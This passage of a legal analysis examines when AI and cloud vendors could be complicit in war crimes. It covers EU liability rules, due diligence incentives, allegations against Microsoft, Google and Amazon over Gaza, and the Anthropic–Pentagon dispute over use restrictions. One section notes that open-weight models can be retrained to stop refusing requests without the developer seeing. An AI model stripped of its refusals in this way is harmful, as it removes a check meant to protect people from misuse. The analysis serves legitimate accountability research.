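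The amendment also removed the EU-wide rule on civil liability, as Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026) notes. Victims now depend on each country's own law to hold a company liable. If the company is found liable, they must receive full compensation. A court can order the company to hand over evidence once victims show that their claim is plausible. That could help relatives who need server logs to prove what an air force asked a model to do, but only if their claim falls within the directive.

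The EU's AI Act is no substitute because it does not apply to AI systems that companies sell or armies use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Its drafters reasoned that international law is the better framework for regulating lethal force, which leaves these systems to the laws of war and complicity. A developer that sells the same model to banks and armies must follow the Act for the banks, and for the army's system too if it is later put to civilian use. The Working Group also points out that the Act lets companies export AI systems that it bans within the EU. A firm could therefore sell a prohibited surveillance tool to a foreign police force.

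The Council of Europe, a separate organisation with 46 member states, adopted a convention on AI and human rights in 2024. The Working Group calls it the first binding international instrument in the field. It applies to public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, but each state decides how far to apply its measures to other companies. It excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. The convention is therefore more likely to apply to a contractor that runs a welfare system for a ministry than to one that runs a targeting system for an air force.

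### Why contributing to harm is broader than complicity in a crime

A company can contribute to harm under the Guiding Principles even if nobody at the company is an accomplice, mainly because the harm need not be a crime. If a faulty model leads an air force to bomb a school by honest mistake, the developer may have contributed to the children's deaths even though nobody committed a crime.

A company can also be responsible without a guilty mind. Under the commentary, a company may contribute to harm it did not foresee "even with the best policies and practices", and it should still help remedy that harm. Omissions also count, which is less often true in criminal law. The responsibility belongs to the company as a whole, so it doesn't matter that the support engineer knew half of the facts and the policy analyst knew the other half.

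The standard can be broad because its consequences are mild. A company that has contributed to harm should stop and make amends, but nobody goes to prison, so it would be unfair to convict an engineer on the same test. A company that admits it "contributed" to a massacre in the UN sense has therefore not admitted complicity, though its lawyers will worry that a judge or a journalist may not see the difference. Some companies may prefer to say they were only "linked" to the harm for this reason, and because they then don't have to pay for a remedy.

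According to the commentary, people may also call a company complicit in a non-legal sense merely because it seems to benefit from an abuse. A cloud company whose share price rises during a war may face that accusation, which is even further from a criminal charge.

### Good faith or guilty knowledge?

Due diligence can help the staff of an AI company in court. If they investigated an air force and found no sign of crimes, their records support their claim that they did not know of any. If they blocked the model from ranking homes, that is evidence that they did not want it to help bomb those homes. In a negligence suit, the company can show what care it took. According to the United Nations commentary, due diligence should help a company show that it took "every reasonable step", but it will not "automatically and fully absolve" the company from liability.

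The danger comes from what the checks may reveal. Take the vendor with 200 customers, of which about four, or 2%, will use its system in atrocities this year. Its staff carry out a first check that catches 80% of those four but also wrongly flags 10% of the others. They then examine the flagged customers more closely, in a review that catches 90% of the guilty and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent. On average, the results are:

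| Group | Customers | Committing atrocities | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Flagged by the first check | 22.8 | 3.2 | 14% |
| Flagged again by the closer review | 3.9 | 2.9 | 75% |
| Cleared at either stage | 196.1 | 1.1 | 0.6% |

The checks give the staff a reason they didn't have before to think that about four particular customers will probably commit crimes. The tribunals' rule requires awareness that a crime will probably follow, and a 75% chance seems to satisfy it. If the vendor keeps supplying those four and one of them commits the crime its staff expected, the review file could become the prosecutor's best evidence.

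A lawyer might therefore advise the vendor not to check its customers. Without checks, its staff still put the chance at 2% for every customer, and the vendor keeps all 200 contracts. A vendor that checks must either lose about four contracts, one of them with an innocent customer, or expose its staff to prosecution. On this argument, a knowledge standard rewards companies for taking less care, and the more thorough a due diligence rule is, the more a company gains by evading it.

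What someone learns in June cannot make her guilty of help she gave in March, so the review endangers only staff who receive bad news about a customer and keep helping it. For the other 196 customers, the review gives staff better evidence that they acted in good faith. By skipping the review, a company would gain only the revenue from about four contracts, three of them with customers that are committing atrocities. That revenue will tempt a company that intends to keep its customers whatever they do, but it gives an honest company little reason to stay ignorant.

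Staying ignorant is also difficult, because journalists publish investigations, campaigners write letters, and the customer's own analysts send requests for technical support. Some courts may find that an employee who ignores all this was wilfully blind. But that doctrine does not apply to a company that organises its work so that the people who read the support requests never see the news reports, unless somebody arranged this because of what they suspected.

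Rules based on what a company should have known deal with that case better. The EU directive contains one, as did the Swiss law that a New York judge applied to BNP Paribas. Under such a rule, a vendor that never looked is worse off than one that looked and acted. But the directive mostly does not cover how customers use products, so the argument about ignorance remains strongest for companies that supply armies.

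Some companies have outside lawyers run their reviews, hoping that legal privilege will keep the results out of court. Privilege may protect the lawyers' report, but it does not cover the underlying facts. An executive who reads that the air force is probably bombing families now knows it, and prosecutors may be able to use her emails or a colleague's testimony to prove that she knew.

### Should due diligence be a defence?

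Making due diligence a legal defence to complicity would be either unnecessary or dangerous, though legislators could use it to reward companies for checking. Staff who checked carefully and found nothing lack the required knowledge, so they need no defence. Staff who found that the air force was murdering civilians, and carried on, should not escape liability because they had followed the due diligence procedure. A narrower defence could protect only suppliers who take all reasonable steps to prevent the crimes, as one commenter on specific direction suggested. If the customer's crimes are serious and continuing, that usually means ending supply.

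A defence makes more sense alongside a new offence that does not depend on knowledge. Under British bribery law, for example, a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win business, even if its directors knew nothing, unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. In 2017, a committee of the British Parliament proposed a similar offence of failing to prevent human rights abuses, with a defence for companies that had carried out effective due diligence. A company could not escape liability under such a law by remaining ignorant of abuses, because the defence would require it to have looked for them.

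The British model would need one large change to cover targeting software. It applies to people who perform services for the company, such as agents and subsidiaries, but an air force that buys the software is a customer. Legislators would have to expressly add customers, and probably limit the offence to dangerous products or to customers about whom there are clear warnings. Without such a limit, a telephone company could be guilty whenever a soldier used its network to order a killing.

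The EU directive contains a more modest protection. A company does not face fines or civil liability under the directive merely for continuing the relationship while it reasonably expects its plan to prevent the harm to succeed. This gives it a reason to write down a problem and try to fix it. The protection does not cover criminal law. It also suits slow problems, such as unsafe working conditions in a factory, much better than air strikes. If an air force bombs four family homes a day, it could bomb about 360 more before a three-month plan worked.

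## What is alleged against cloud and AI companies over Gaza, and what would have to be proved?

Human rights groups accuse Microsoft, Google and Amazon of helping Israel commit atrocity crimes in Gaza. Microsoft and Google dispute the main accusations, and Israel says its army follows international law. No court has tested these claims. The most detailed public evidence concerns Microsoft's dealings with Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit.

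### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two Israeli-Palestinian outlets reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on leaked Microsoft documents.

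Unit 8200 could previously store the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. Its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit on a separate, customised area of Azure. By July 2025, according to the leaked documents, Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units buy cloud services from Microsoft.

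The most serious allegation comes from three unnamed Israeli intelligence sources, who said the army had used the recordings to plan deadly airstrikes in Gaza. They did not link the recordings to any particular strike. Several sources also said the system had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians, and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting. The Israeli army said after publication that Microsoft had never worked with it "on the storage or processing of data", which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft itself found a few weeks later.

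### What Microsoft's reviews found

Microsoft had already carried out one review after earlier press reports and staff protests. In May 2025 it announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

After the August article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate the new allegations. On 25 September Microsoft's president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the investigators had found evidence supporting "elements" of the *Guardian*'s reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled the subscriptions concerned. The investigators relied on the company's own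 accounts, emails and messages and did not open any of the ministry's files.

Microsoft's board later put the finding more strongly, telling shareholders that some of the ministry's use had "violated our terms of service" (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *International law experts caution Microsoft of potential civil and criminal liability*).

In June 2026 the company announced that the review was complete, according to Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls following inquiry* (2026). The final report, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, has four pages of substance and adds almost nothing to the September findings. Microsoft still supplies the ministry with software, cloud storage and AI services, including translation. It promises stricter checks before signing national security contracts and a closer look at how it handles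 employees' security clearances outside the United States. The second promise could matter for complicity, because an employee with a foreign clearance may know what a customer is doing and be forbidden to tell head office.

So Microsoft accepts that a military customer broke its rules against mass surveillance of civilians. It has not said whether the stored calls helped anyone plan a strike.

### The letters to Microsoft

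On 2 December 2025 seven organisations wrote to Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Brad Smith, warning that the company and its officers could be liable for aiding and abetting genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Abolitionist Law Center's *Notice of Exposure to Liability for Involvement in Grave Human Rights Violations* (2025) relies on the customary international law test of substantial effect and knowledge. Its evidence comes mostly from press investigations, which reported that the Israeli army's use of Microsoft's AI products was 64 times higher in March 2024 than in September 2023. They also reported that in the war's first nine months the Israeli defence ministry bought 19,000 hours of engineering support for $10 million, equivalent to about 13 engineers working full time.

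The organisations also list customers that they say kept their services after September 2025. A prosecutor would still have much to find out about each one.

| Customer or system | Service Microsoft allegedly supplies | What a prosecutor would need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Ofek, an air force unit that manages a bank of potential targets | Communications and messaging | Whether officers used the service to prepare unlawful strikes |
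| Mamram, the army's central computing unit | Cloud storage and urgent support early in the war | Which systems the storage kept running |
| Unit 81, which develops spying technology | Cloud services and support | What the unit built with them, and who used it |
| Rolling Stone, a registry that tracks Palestinians' movements | Technology used to maintain it | Whether officials used it for persecution or unlawful detention |
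| Al-Munaseq, an app for military permits | Hosting on Azure | The same |

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asked Microsoft to respond to the letter and received no answer. At the annual meeting that month, 26% of shareholders backed a proposal for better checks on customers in conflicts, though the board had opposed it.

A second letter followed on 7 December 2026. According to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026), it demanded that Microsoft publish the full factual findings on Unit 8200 and order an independent investigation of all its Israeli government contracts. The first demand is fair, because Microsoft promised in August 2025 to share the review's factual findings with the public, and a few sentences about storage in the Netherlands and AI services hardly do that.

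### Google, Amazon and Project Nimbus

In April 2021 Israel chose Google and Amazon Web Services to supply cloud computing and AI to its government under a contract called Project Nimbus. *Google’s Aiding of Israel’s Genocide Against Palestinians* (Center for Constitutional Rights, 2026) gives the contract's value as $1.2 billion. The companies have not published the contract, so its terms are known mainly from leaks.

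In May 2026 three legal groups sent Google a warning much like the one to Microsoft. Abolitionist Law Center's *Notice of Exposure to Liability for Involvement in Grave Human Rights Violations* (2026) cites reports by The Intercept, an American news site, that Nimbus customers are exempt from Google's usual terms, which forbid uses that can cause death or serious injury. Google and the Israeli government agreed on "adjusted" terms instead. Two state-owned arms manufacturers, Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries, reportedly must buy their cloud services through Nimbus.

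Google, by contrast, has said that Israeli ministries using Nimbus agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy, and that the work is not directed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or ...". Both accounts could be literally true if Google means the adjusted terms.

In October 2025 the *Guardian*, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the contract also bars Google and Amazon from suspending Israel's access, even if its use breaks their rules. If so, neither company could suspend access, as Microsoft did in September, without breaching its contract. This would leave the companies with very little leverage, but it would not excuse their staff, because a promise to keep supplying a customer does not make it lawful to help the customer commit murder.

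The same investigation described a secret system for warning Israel when a foreign court orders one of the companies to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel. The company is to signal which country it is through a small coded payment. Both companies have denied evading their legal obligations. Israel was worried about foreign courts. +972 Magazine quotes a 2022 Justice Ministry opinion that due diligence laws in France and Germany might lead to orders restricting services to Israel. Investigators will need cloud records to prove almost anything about these cases, so a system that warns the customer would matter a great deal.

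The best evidence of knowledge in the letter to Google is that, before the company signed the contract, internal and outside consultants reportedly recommended withholding certain tools from the Israeli military because of the risk that it would use them to violate human rights. This advice bears much more directly on Google's product than a newspaper report about the war does. But it shows only that Google was aware of a risk in 2021, not that it knew particular crimes would probably follow.

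The letter's evidence of help from Google is uneven. It cites a whistleblower's allegation, reported by the *Washington Post*, that Google helped an Israeli military contractor with AI. It also cites the army's reported use of Google Photos to identify faces in Gaza. Google answered at the time that Photos is a free product available to anyone and does not identify unknown people. A soldier who uploads pictures to a consumer app gets little from Google that other users don't. The groups also cite Israeli government advertisements on Google's platforms, which are even less connected to any killing.

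Amazon has attracted less attention than Google. But after Microsoft cut off Unit 8200, Israeli sources reportedly said that some of the data would move to Amazon's cloud. If it did, Amazon's staff accepted the data after Microsoft had publicly explained why it was ending the service.

### The special rapporteur's report

Francesca Albanese is the UN special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, an independent expert who does not speak for the UN as a whole. In *From economy of occupation to economy of genocide* (2025), she named dozens of companies, from arms makers to banks, that she said sustained Israel's occupation and its campaign in Gaza. She wrote that Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Amazon gave Israel virtually government-wide access to their cloud and AI technology, and that Azure and Nimbus had provided critical capacity when the army's own cloud became overloaded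 in October 2023. She urged the ICC and national prosecutors to investigate executives and companies.

Israel called the report legally groundless, defamatory and an abuse of her office. The United States sanctioned her in July 2025, citing among other things her letters to American companies and her calls for prosecutions. A better objection to relying on the report in a criminal case is that it covers too many companies in too few pages to trace a particular service to a particular attack, as a complicity charge would require.

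### Lavender and the Gospel

Two Israeli targeting systems come up in nearly every accusation. Lavender reportedly rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to be militants, and the Gospel recommends buildings to bomb. In April 2024 +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds approving a target. The army denies using AI to identify militants and describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

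The army's own intelligence staff reportedly developed both systems. Palantir, which supplies other software to Israel's military, has denied involvement in either of them.

The closest public link between the targeting systems and a commercial service comes from a February 2025 Associated Press report, which Abolitionist Law Center cites. According to the report, officers used Azure to transcribe, translate and search intercepted messages, for instance to find people giving each other directions. They could then check the results against the army's own AI system to find a location. On that account, Azure supplied information to people who also used the targeting systems. No public evidence appears to show that Lavender or the Gospel runs on Microsoft's, Google's or Amazon's cloud, so a prosecutor could not treat a contract with one of those companies as a contract for Lavender.

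### The underlying crime

A prosecutor who wanted to charge someone at Microsoft would first need to identify a crime. The breach that Microsoft found is not one by itself, and the Rome Statute contains no offence of mass surveillance. The prosecutor would have to show that the surveillance helped with a crime the Statute does cover, such as an attack on civilians, unlawful imprisonment or persecution.

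Both letters overstate the International Court of Justice's January 2024 order when they cite it as finding it "plausible" that Israel was committing genocide. The judges held that at least some of the *rights* South Africa claimed on behalf of Palestinians were plausible, including their right to protection from genocide. They did not decide whether genocide was happening, and the case is still pending. The UN commission of inquiry's finding of genocide, which Israel rejects, is not a conviction.

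The ICC's warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant are more useful to the prosecutor, though they do not mention genocide. They mainly concern starvation and the denial of aid, and it is not obvious how stored phone calls would help with either. The warrants also cover attacks on civilians, but the judges said the evidence let them make findings on only two incidents.

The organisations also cite an investigation that calculated that 83% of the people killed in Gaza were civilians. The reporters compared the number of fighters Israeli intelligence had listed by name as dead with the total death toll. The army disputed the figures. Even if the percentage is right, it is not evidence that an officer knew a particular attack was unlawful. A case about Azure would be strongest if it began with an attack for which that knowledge could be shown.

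### The effect of Microsoft's services on an attack

The prosecutor would then have to connect Microsoft to that attack. She would want the strike's target file, the recordings or translations it relied on, and a log showing that they came from Azure. None of this is public. Israel holds the target files, and Microsoft says it does not look at its customers' content.

The main evidence on storage comes from the three sources who spoke of airstrikes. If an analyst found a man's address in a call that the unit could keep only because of Azure, and officers then bombed the house knowing that only his family was in it, the storage would probably have had a substantial effect on the crime. This would be harder to show if the unit already suspected the man, because it could store suspects' calls on its own servers.

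A translated message can lead directly to a target, so the causal link between translation and an attack may be shorter than for storage. But an intelligence officer told the Associated Press that he had seen targeting mistakes caused by faulty machine translation. If a bad translation led officers to honestly mistake a family for fighters, there might be no crime for Microsoft's staff to be complicit in.

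The 64-fold increase in the army's use of other AI services is hard to interpret without knowing the starting point or what the army used them for. The Abolitionist Law Center notes that much of the use was on systems cut off from the internet, which suggests the work was sensitive but also means Microsoft could probably see less of it.

The organisations go further and claim that Israel could not have carried out its campaign at such speed and scale without Microsoft. They point out that the army's own servers were overloaded, and that an Israeli colonel credited cloud companies with "very significant operational effectiveness". Yet one of +972 Magazine's sources said it would have been much cheaper for Unit 8200 to buy its own servers. The claim is probably too strong, but the prosecutor doesn't need to prove it, because customary law does not require the crime to have been impossible without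 the help.

A prosecutor who could not trace any single attack to the companies' services could try to rely on the approach in the Charles Taylor case and connect the services to a criminal plan. She would first have to prove that the plan existed, which Israel denies.

### What staff knew before and after the letters

By late 2024 Microsoft's executives almost certainly knew that Israel's leaders were accused of serious crimes. The ICC had issued arrest warrants, and the company's own employees were protesting outside its offices. But an accomplice must also know that her help assists the crimes, and the evidence of that knowledge differs from person to person.

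According to +972 Magazine, the leaked documents show that Unit 8200 told Microsoft it meant to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including top secret material. One intelligence source said that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to be told exactly what the data was, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out", since the unit had told Microsoft it was running out of space for audio files. If that is right, some managers may have realised that they were storing intercepted calls. To be accomplices to an unlawful killing, they would also have had to realise that the army was using the calls to help carry out such a killing. Nothing public shows that Nadella knew either of these things, and Microsoft denies that its leaders were involved.

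On 6 August 2025, the *Guardian* and +972 Magazine published a specific allegation that calls stored on Azure had helped to plan deadly strikes. Microsoft cut off the services 50 days later. Its executives knew of the allegation during those weeks, but it would be difficult to prove that they already believed it, because the sources were anonymous and the company was investigating. Ending the services is good evidence that they did not want to assist surveillance of this kind.

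The December letter therefore matters mostly for the services that continued. It named the units and was sent to two identifiable people, who could no longer say they had not been told. But it did not prove its claims, and an executive who read it and honestly thought the organisations were wrong would still lack knowledge. That position would be easier to defend if the executive had checked the claims instead of filing the letter away.

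Microsoft can't easily argue that its privacy rules stopped it from checking, because its investigators found the breach by Unit 8200 without opening customers' files. They could examine the billing records and emails about Ofek in the same way, but Microsoft has not said whether anyone did. The rule against opening files doesn't itself look like wilful blindness, since it applies to everyone and is older than the allegations.

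The first letter is of limited use as evidence because it arrived about seven weeks after the October 2025 ceasefire. It reported that more than 300 Palestinians had been killed since the ceasefire began. A year later, Tech Justice Law put that figure above 1,400 and the total since October 2023 above 74,000. On those numbers, about 1,100 of the deaths, or 1.5%, came after the letter. For the earlier deaths, a prosecutor would need evidence of what staff knew at the time, and the letter would mainly help her decide where to look for it.

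### Purpose

No public document suggests that anyone at Microsoft wanted civilians to die. The leaked files show a commercial motive, describing the work with Unit 8200 as "an incredibly powerful brand moment" and estimating that it would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Engineers did customise Azure for the unit, but they did so to keep its data separate and secure, which is very different from customising it for a crime. Microsoft says it offers similar protection to banks and retailers.

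An ICC prosecutor would therefore do better to charge a contribution to a group's crime, for which knowing the group's intention is enough. The court treats Gaza as part of a member state, Palestine, so it could in principle try an American executive. Israel disputes the court's jurisdiction.

### Has anyone opened a case?

No criminal case against Microsoft, Google, Amazon or their staff over Gaza appears to be public, but one could still exist because prosecutors often keep early inquiries secret.

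The letter to Google threatened claims in the United States, partly under the Alien Tort Statute and the Torture Victim Protection Act, but five weeks later the Supreme Court's ruling for Cisco ended claims against accomplices under both statutes. The letter also cites the federal crimes of genocide and war crimes, but only federal prosecutors can bring those charges, and they work for a government that has imposed sanctions on Albanese for urging similar action.

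More legal activity is taking place under European data protection law. On 7 December 2026 two campaign groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft over the permit app, which Palestinians must use to request permission to work, seek medical care or visit family. According to Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*, the groups rely on a whistleblower's records showing that Dutch servers handle the app's security and login functions. Federalna's *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski nadzor Palestinaca* (2026) adds that permit holders must confirm their return to the West Bank by sending a selfie with their location. The groups warned that the app could allow round-the-clock tracking, but said they had not shown that anyone used it that way.

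Microsoft replied that it took the allegations seriously and would answer the regulator's questions. It said it does not monitor what customers run on its cloud, for privacy reasons, and that all customers must follow its terms. If the Dutch authority takes up the case, it won't have to decide whether anyone committed an atrocity, and it can demand documents from Microsoft that campaigners have so far seen only through leaks.

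## Which ways of supplying AI come closest to complicity?

A vendor comes closest to complicity when its own engineers help soldiers choose targets and can see what the soldiers do with the results. It is furthest from complicity when it publishes a model for anyone to download. To compare five forms of supply, suppose the customer in each case is the air force that lawfully bombs barracks but also bombs the homes of fighters' families, under a secret policy that its commanders have adopted. The vendor's staff want revenue and do not care about the bombing either way.

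### A targeting system built for one army

A defence contractor builds software that ranks houses as targets for this air force and nobody else. If the system's records show that it proposed the family homes, its effect on the attacks is easy to establish. It is harder to establish that the contractor's help was directed at those attacks, because the air force also uses the system to find barracks.

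The contractor's engineers may learn what the customer intends from its data. Suppose the air force sends them 5,000 past targets, each marked as approved or rejected, and asks them to train the system to imitate its officers' decisions. An engineer notices that 500 of the approved targets are labeled "family home, no fighter present". If she trains the system on them anyway, she makes it better at selecting such targets, knowing what the officers intend. That would probably satisfy even the Perišić judges, who required help to be directed at the crime. A contractor that delivered finished software and never saw the data would be more like an arms maker, whose staff know only what they hear from others.

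At the ICC, the engineer could argue that she lacked the purpose of facilitating the killings because she would have been just as happy with a list of barracks. The argument would fail under Thomas Weigend's reading of Article 25(3)(c), because she wants the air force to use the system and knows what it will do. Prosecutors could avoid that dispute by charging her under Article 25(3)(d).

### A general model with the vendor's engineers on site

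Another vendor sells the air force the same model it sells to banks, but sends six engineers to the air base to connect it to drone video and intercepted calls. An engineer who writes the instructions for ranking houses has in effect turned the general-purpose model into a targeting system. She may also hear the officers talking and see Saturday's target list on her screen while she fixes a fault.

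The arguments about remoteness that helped Perišić would not help her. If she agreed on the plan with the officers and carried out an essential part of it, she could even be a principal. But her managers may know nothing, especially if her security clearance forbids her to tell them. Her colleague who maintains the payroll system at the same base may be no closer to the crime than the baker who supplies the base with bread.

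### A general model reached over the internet

Suppose an air force analyst uses an ordinary account to have the model translate an intercepted call or work out when a man usually gets home. The answer could have a substantial effect on one attack. But the vendor gives every customer the same service, so nothing suggests that the vendor directed its help at the crime.

The vendor's staff are also unlikely to know when a conversation concerns an atrocity. Many vendors use software to scan for dangerous requests, but a single warning is weak evidence of one. Suppose that ten of a day's 10 million conversations concern an atrocity, and that the software catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would produce nine correct warnings and about 10,000 false ones, so the chance that any one warning is correct is less than 0.1%.

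The case for complicity is stronger if the air force has signed a contract in its own name and one of the developer's employees reads its queries. The people who then decide to keep the account open are knowingly helping. At the ICC they would have a good argument that they lacked the required purpose, and translating a few calls might be too small a contribution to count as significant.

### A model inside a classified network

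Anthropic, which supplies Claude to the Pentagon, is a well-documented example of a vendor that cannot see how its customer uses its product. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts. A safeguard gives the prompts risk scores, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

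Anthropic also cannot alter or shut down a deployed model. It can only train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before the department uses it.

Supplying a model this way is more like selling a rifle than running a service, because the vendor helps mainly by delivering each model. What its staff know on the delivery date therefore matters most. Delivering a replacement later, or fixing a fault at the air force's request, would be a new act of help.

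Accepting such a contract is not in itself wilful blindness, because an army has ordinary reasons to hide its prompts from a vendor. It would look more like wilful blindness if the vendor already suspected the bombing and moved the air force onto a closed network so that the vendor's own staff would see nothing.

### Open weights

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers its developer sets by training it, can run the model on their own computers and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developer cannot see this or recall the copies. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some from military institutes, described an intelligence tool they had built on Meta's Llama model, although Meta's licence prohibited military use. Meta said the use was unauthorised.

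A downloaded model can contribute as much to an attack as a rented one, though a prosecutor would have to separate the developer's contribution from that of the people who adapted the model. The developer's staff are unlikely to know of any particular user's crimes when they publish the weights, and being sure that someone among a million users will commit a crime is not enough for complicity.

The developer's staff are therefore safe from liability for complicity in almost every case. They would not be safe if they published a version for finding family homes because the commanders had asked for it, or if they kept answering the air force's technical questions after learning what it was doing.

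This result is uncomfortable because a developer that publishes the weights avoids most of the legal risk while giving up one of its most useful safeguards, the power to withdraw the model.

### The five forms compared

The last two columns assume that the staff keep helping once they have the knowledge described.

| Form of supply | Effect on the attacks | Direction at the crime | What staff are likely to know | Customary law | Rome Statute |
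|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System built for one army | Large and usually recorded | Only if somebody tunes it for family homes | A lot, if they train it on the army's data | Can be guilty | Can be guilty of a common-purpose contribution; aiding depends on the reading of "purpose" |
| General model, engineers on site | Large and traceable to particular people | Likely if an engineer works on the lists | The most | Can be guilty | The same |
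| General model over the internet | Anything from trivial to large | None | Little until a person reads the queries | Can be guilty after that | Purpose is hard to prove, and the contribution may be too small |
| Model in a classified network | Possibly large, but the army holds the records | None | Mainly what outsiders report | Can be guilty for later deliveries and support | The same limit, and outside reports may not make them certain enough |
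| Open weights | Possibly large, but shared with whoever adapted the model | None | Nothing about the particular user | Almost never guilty | Almost never guilty |

### The facts that move a case

Customisation matters most where the law requires purpose. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to American criminal law on generative AI, compares two prosecutions that depended on it. Staff at Backpage, a website for prostitution advertisements, edited the advertisements to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted others. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings from federal agencies and Congress, but it treated them like its other customers. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial without explanation. The judge had reportedly doubted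 that they could prove FedEx's intent.

FedEx's success is a poor guide to customary law, under which knowledge is enough, but a better guide to Article 25(3)(c), which requires a purpose of facilitating the crime. A vendor that keeps serving the air force as it serves a bank may merely be indifferent, but adding a "family at home" filter is hard to explain except as help with the crime.

If a vendor continues to support its system, its staff have more chances to assist attacks and to learn about them. An update that helps the system find houses faster may have a substantial effect on the next attack, while a repair to the login page probably won't.

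Monitoring, like due diligence, harms the staff only if they find misuse and carry on.

A warning from outsiders carries more weight if it names the unit, the product and particular strikes, and includes evidence that the recipient can check. It can carry less weight if officials let the company carry on. In the FedEx case, the judge wanted to hear from two drug enforcement agents who had been in regular contact with the company and had never told it to stop shipping. An AI vendor could point to a defence ministry that knew of the complaints and kept approving its exports, though this would not help staff who had seen the lists themselves.

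A vendor that can cut off the service can't plausibly claim it was helpless. Under customary law, the most damaging fact is that it kept supplying the customer after receiving convincing notice.

### Use policies as evidence

Both sides in a complicity trial would cite the contract's use policy, which lists what the customer may not do with the product.

The vendor's lawyers would argue that a ban on attacking civilians shows that the staff did not want such attacks. The ban also gives the vendor a contractual reason to end the service. The prosecutor would reply that the vendor must have thought of such attacks in order to ban them. Both arguments are sound but limited. A ban that applies to every customer shows only that the vendor foresaw misuse by somebody, not that it knew this air force would probably bomb civilians. If courts treated bans as proof of guilty knowledge, companies would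 stop writing them.

The policy's contents matter more than its existence. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes a Pentagon policy that allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Neither prohibition would stop an analyst from using Claude to find a family's house for a strike if an officer approved the strike, so the policy is weak evidence that Anthropic cared about preventing that kind of crime. The policy was also only contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

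In June 2026 five human rights and technology organisations filed a brief supporting neither side in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Tech Justice Law Project's *Brief of Amici Curiae Human Rights and Technology Justice Organizations* (2026) argues that permissive use policies could be evidence of Anthropic's complicity in war crimes. It also criticises the company for supplying models it had "instructed to assume" that Pentagon operators had lawful authority.

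That instruction is a form of customisation, because the model may then do things for a soldier that it would refuse to do for the public. But it serves lawful operations as well as unlawful ones, and a model can't reliably check an officer's orders. It would be much stronger evidence if a vendor added it after learning that the customer was killing civilians.

The timing of changes to a policy matters for the same reason. Bechrakis, who traces OpenAI's successive rules on military use, calls them evolving commitments that companies can revise. A general revision shows little, but if the vendor deleted its ban on targeting homes two weeks after the air force complained that the ban was slowing its analysts down, the emails in which staff explained the change could be the best evidence in the case.

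A vendor's rules do not replace the army's own duties. In *Collaboration without over-reliance*, Bruun and Goussac (2026) support considering the laws of war when companies design military AI, but warn that states may rely too heavily on industry to make the systems lawful.

### When a state wants the limits removed

According to Judge Lin's order, the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its use restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company based its proposals on its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

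On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. The war with Iran began the next day.

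Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and that the label was unlawful. On 25 September, an appeal court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, finding "ample support" for the view that continuing to use it posed a security risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)). Neither case is about whether the strikes in Iran were lawful.

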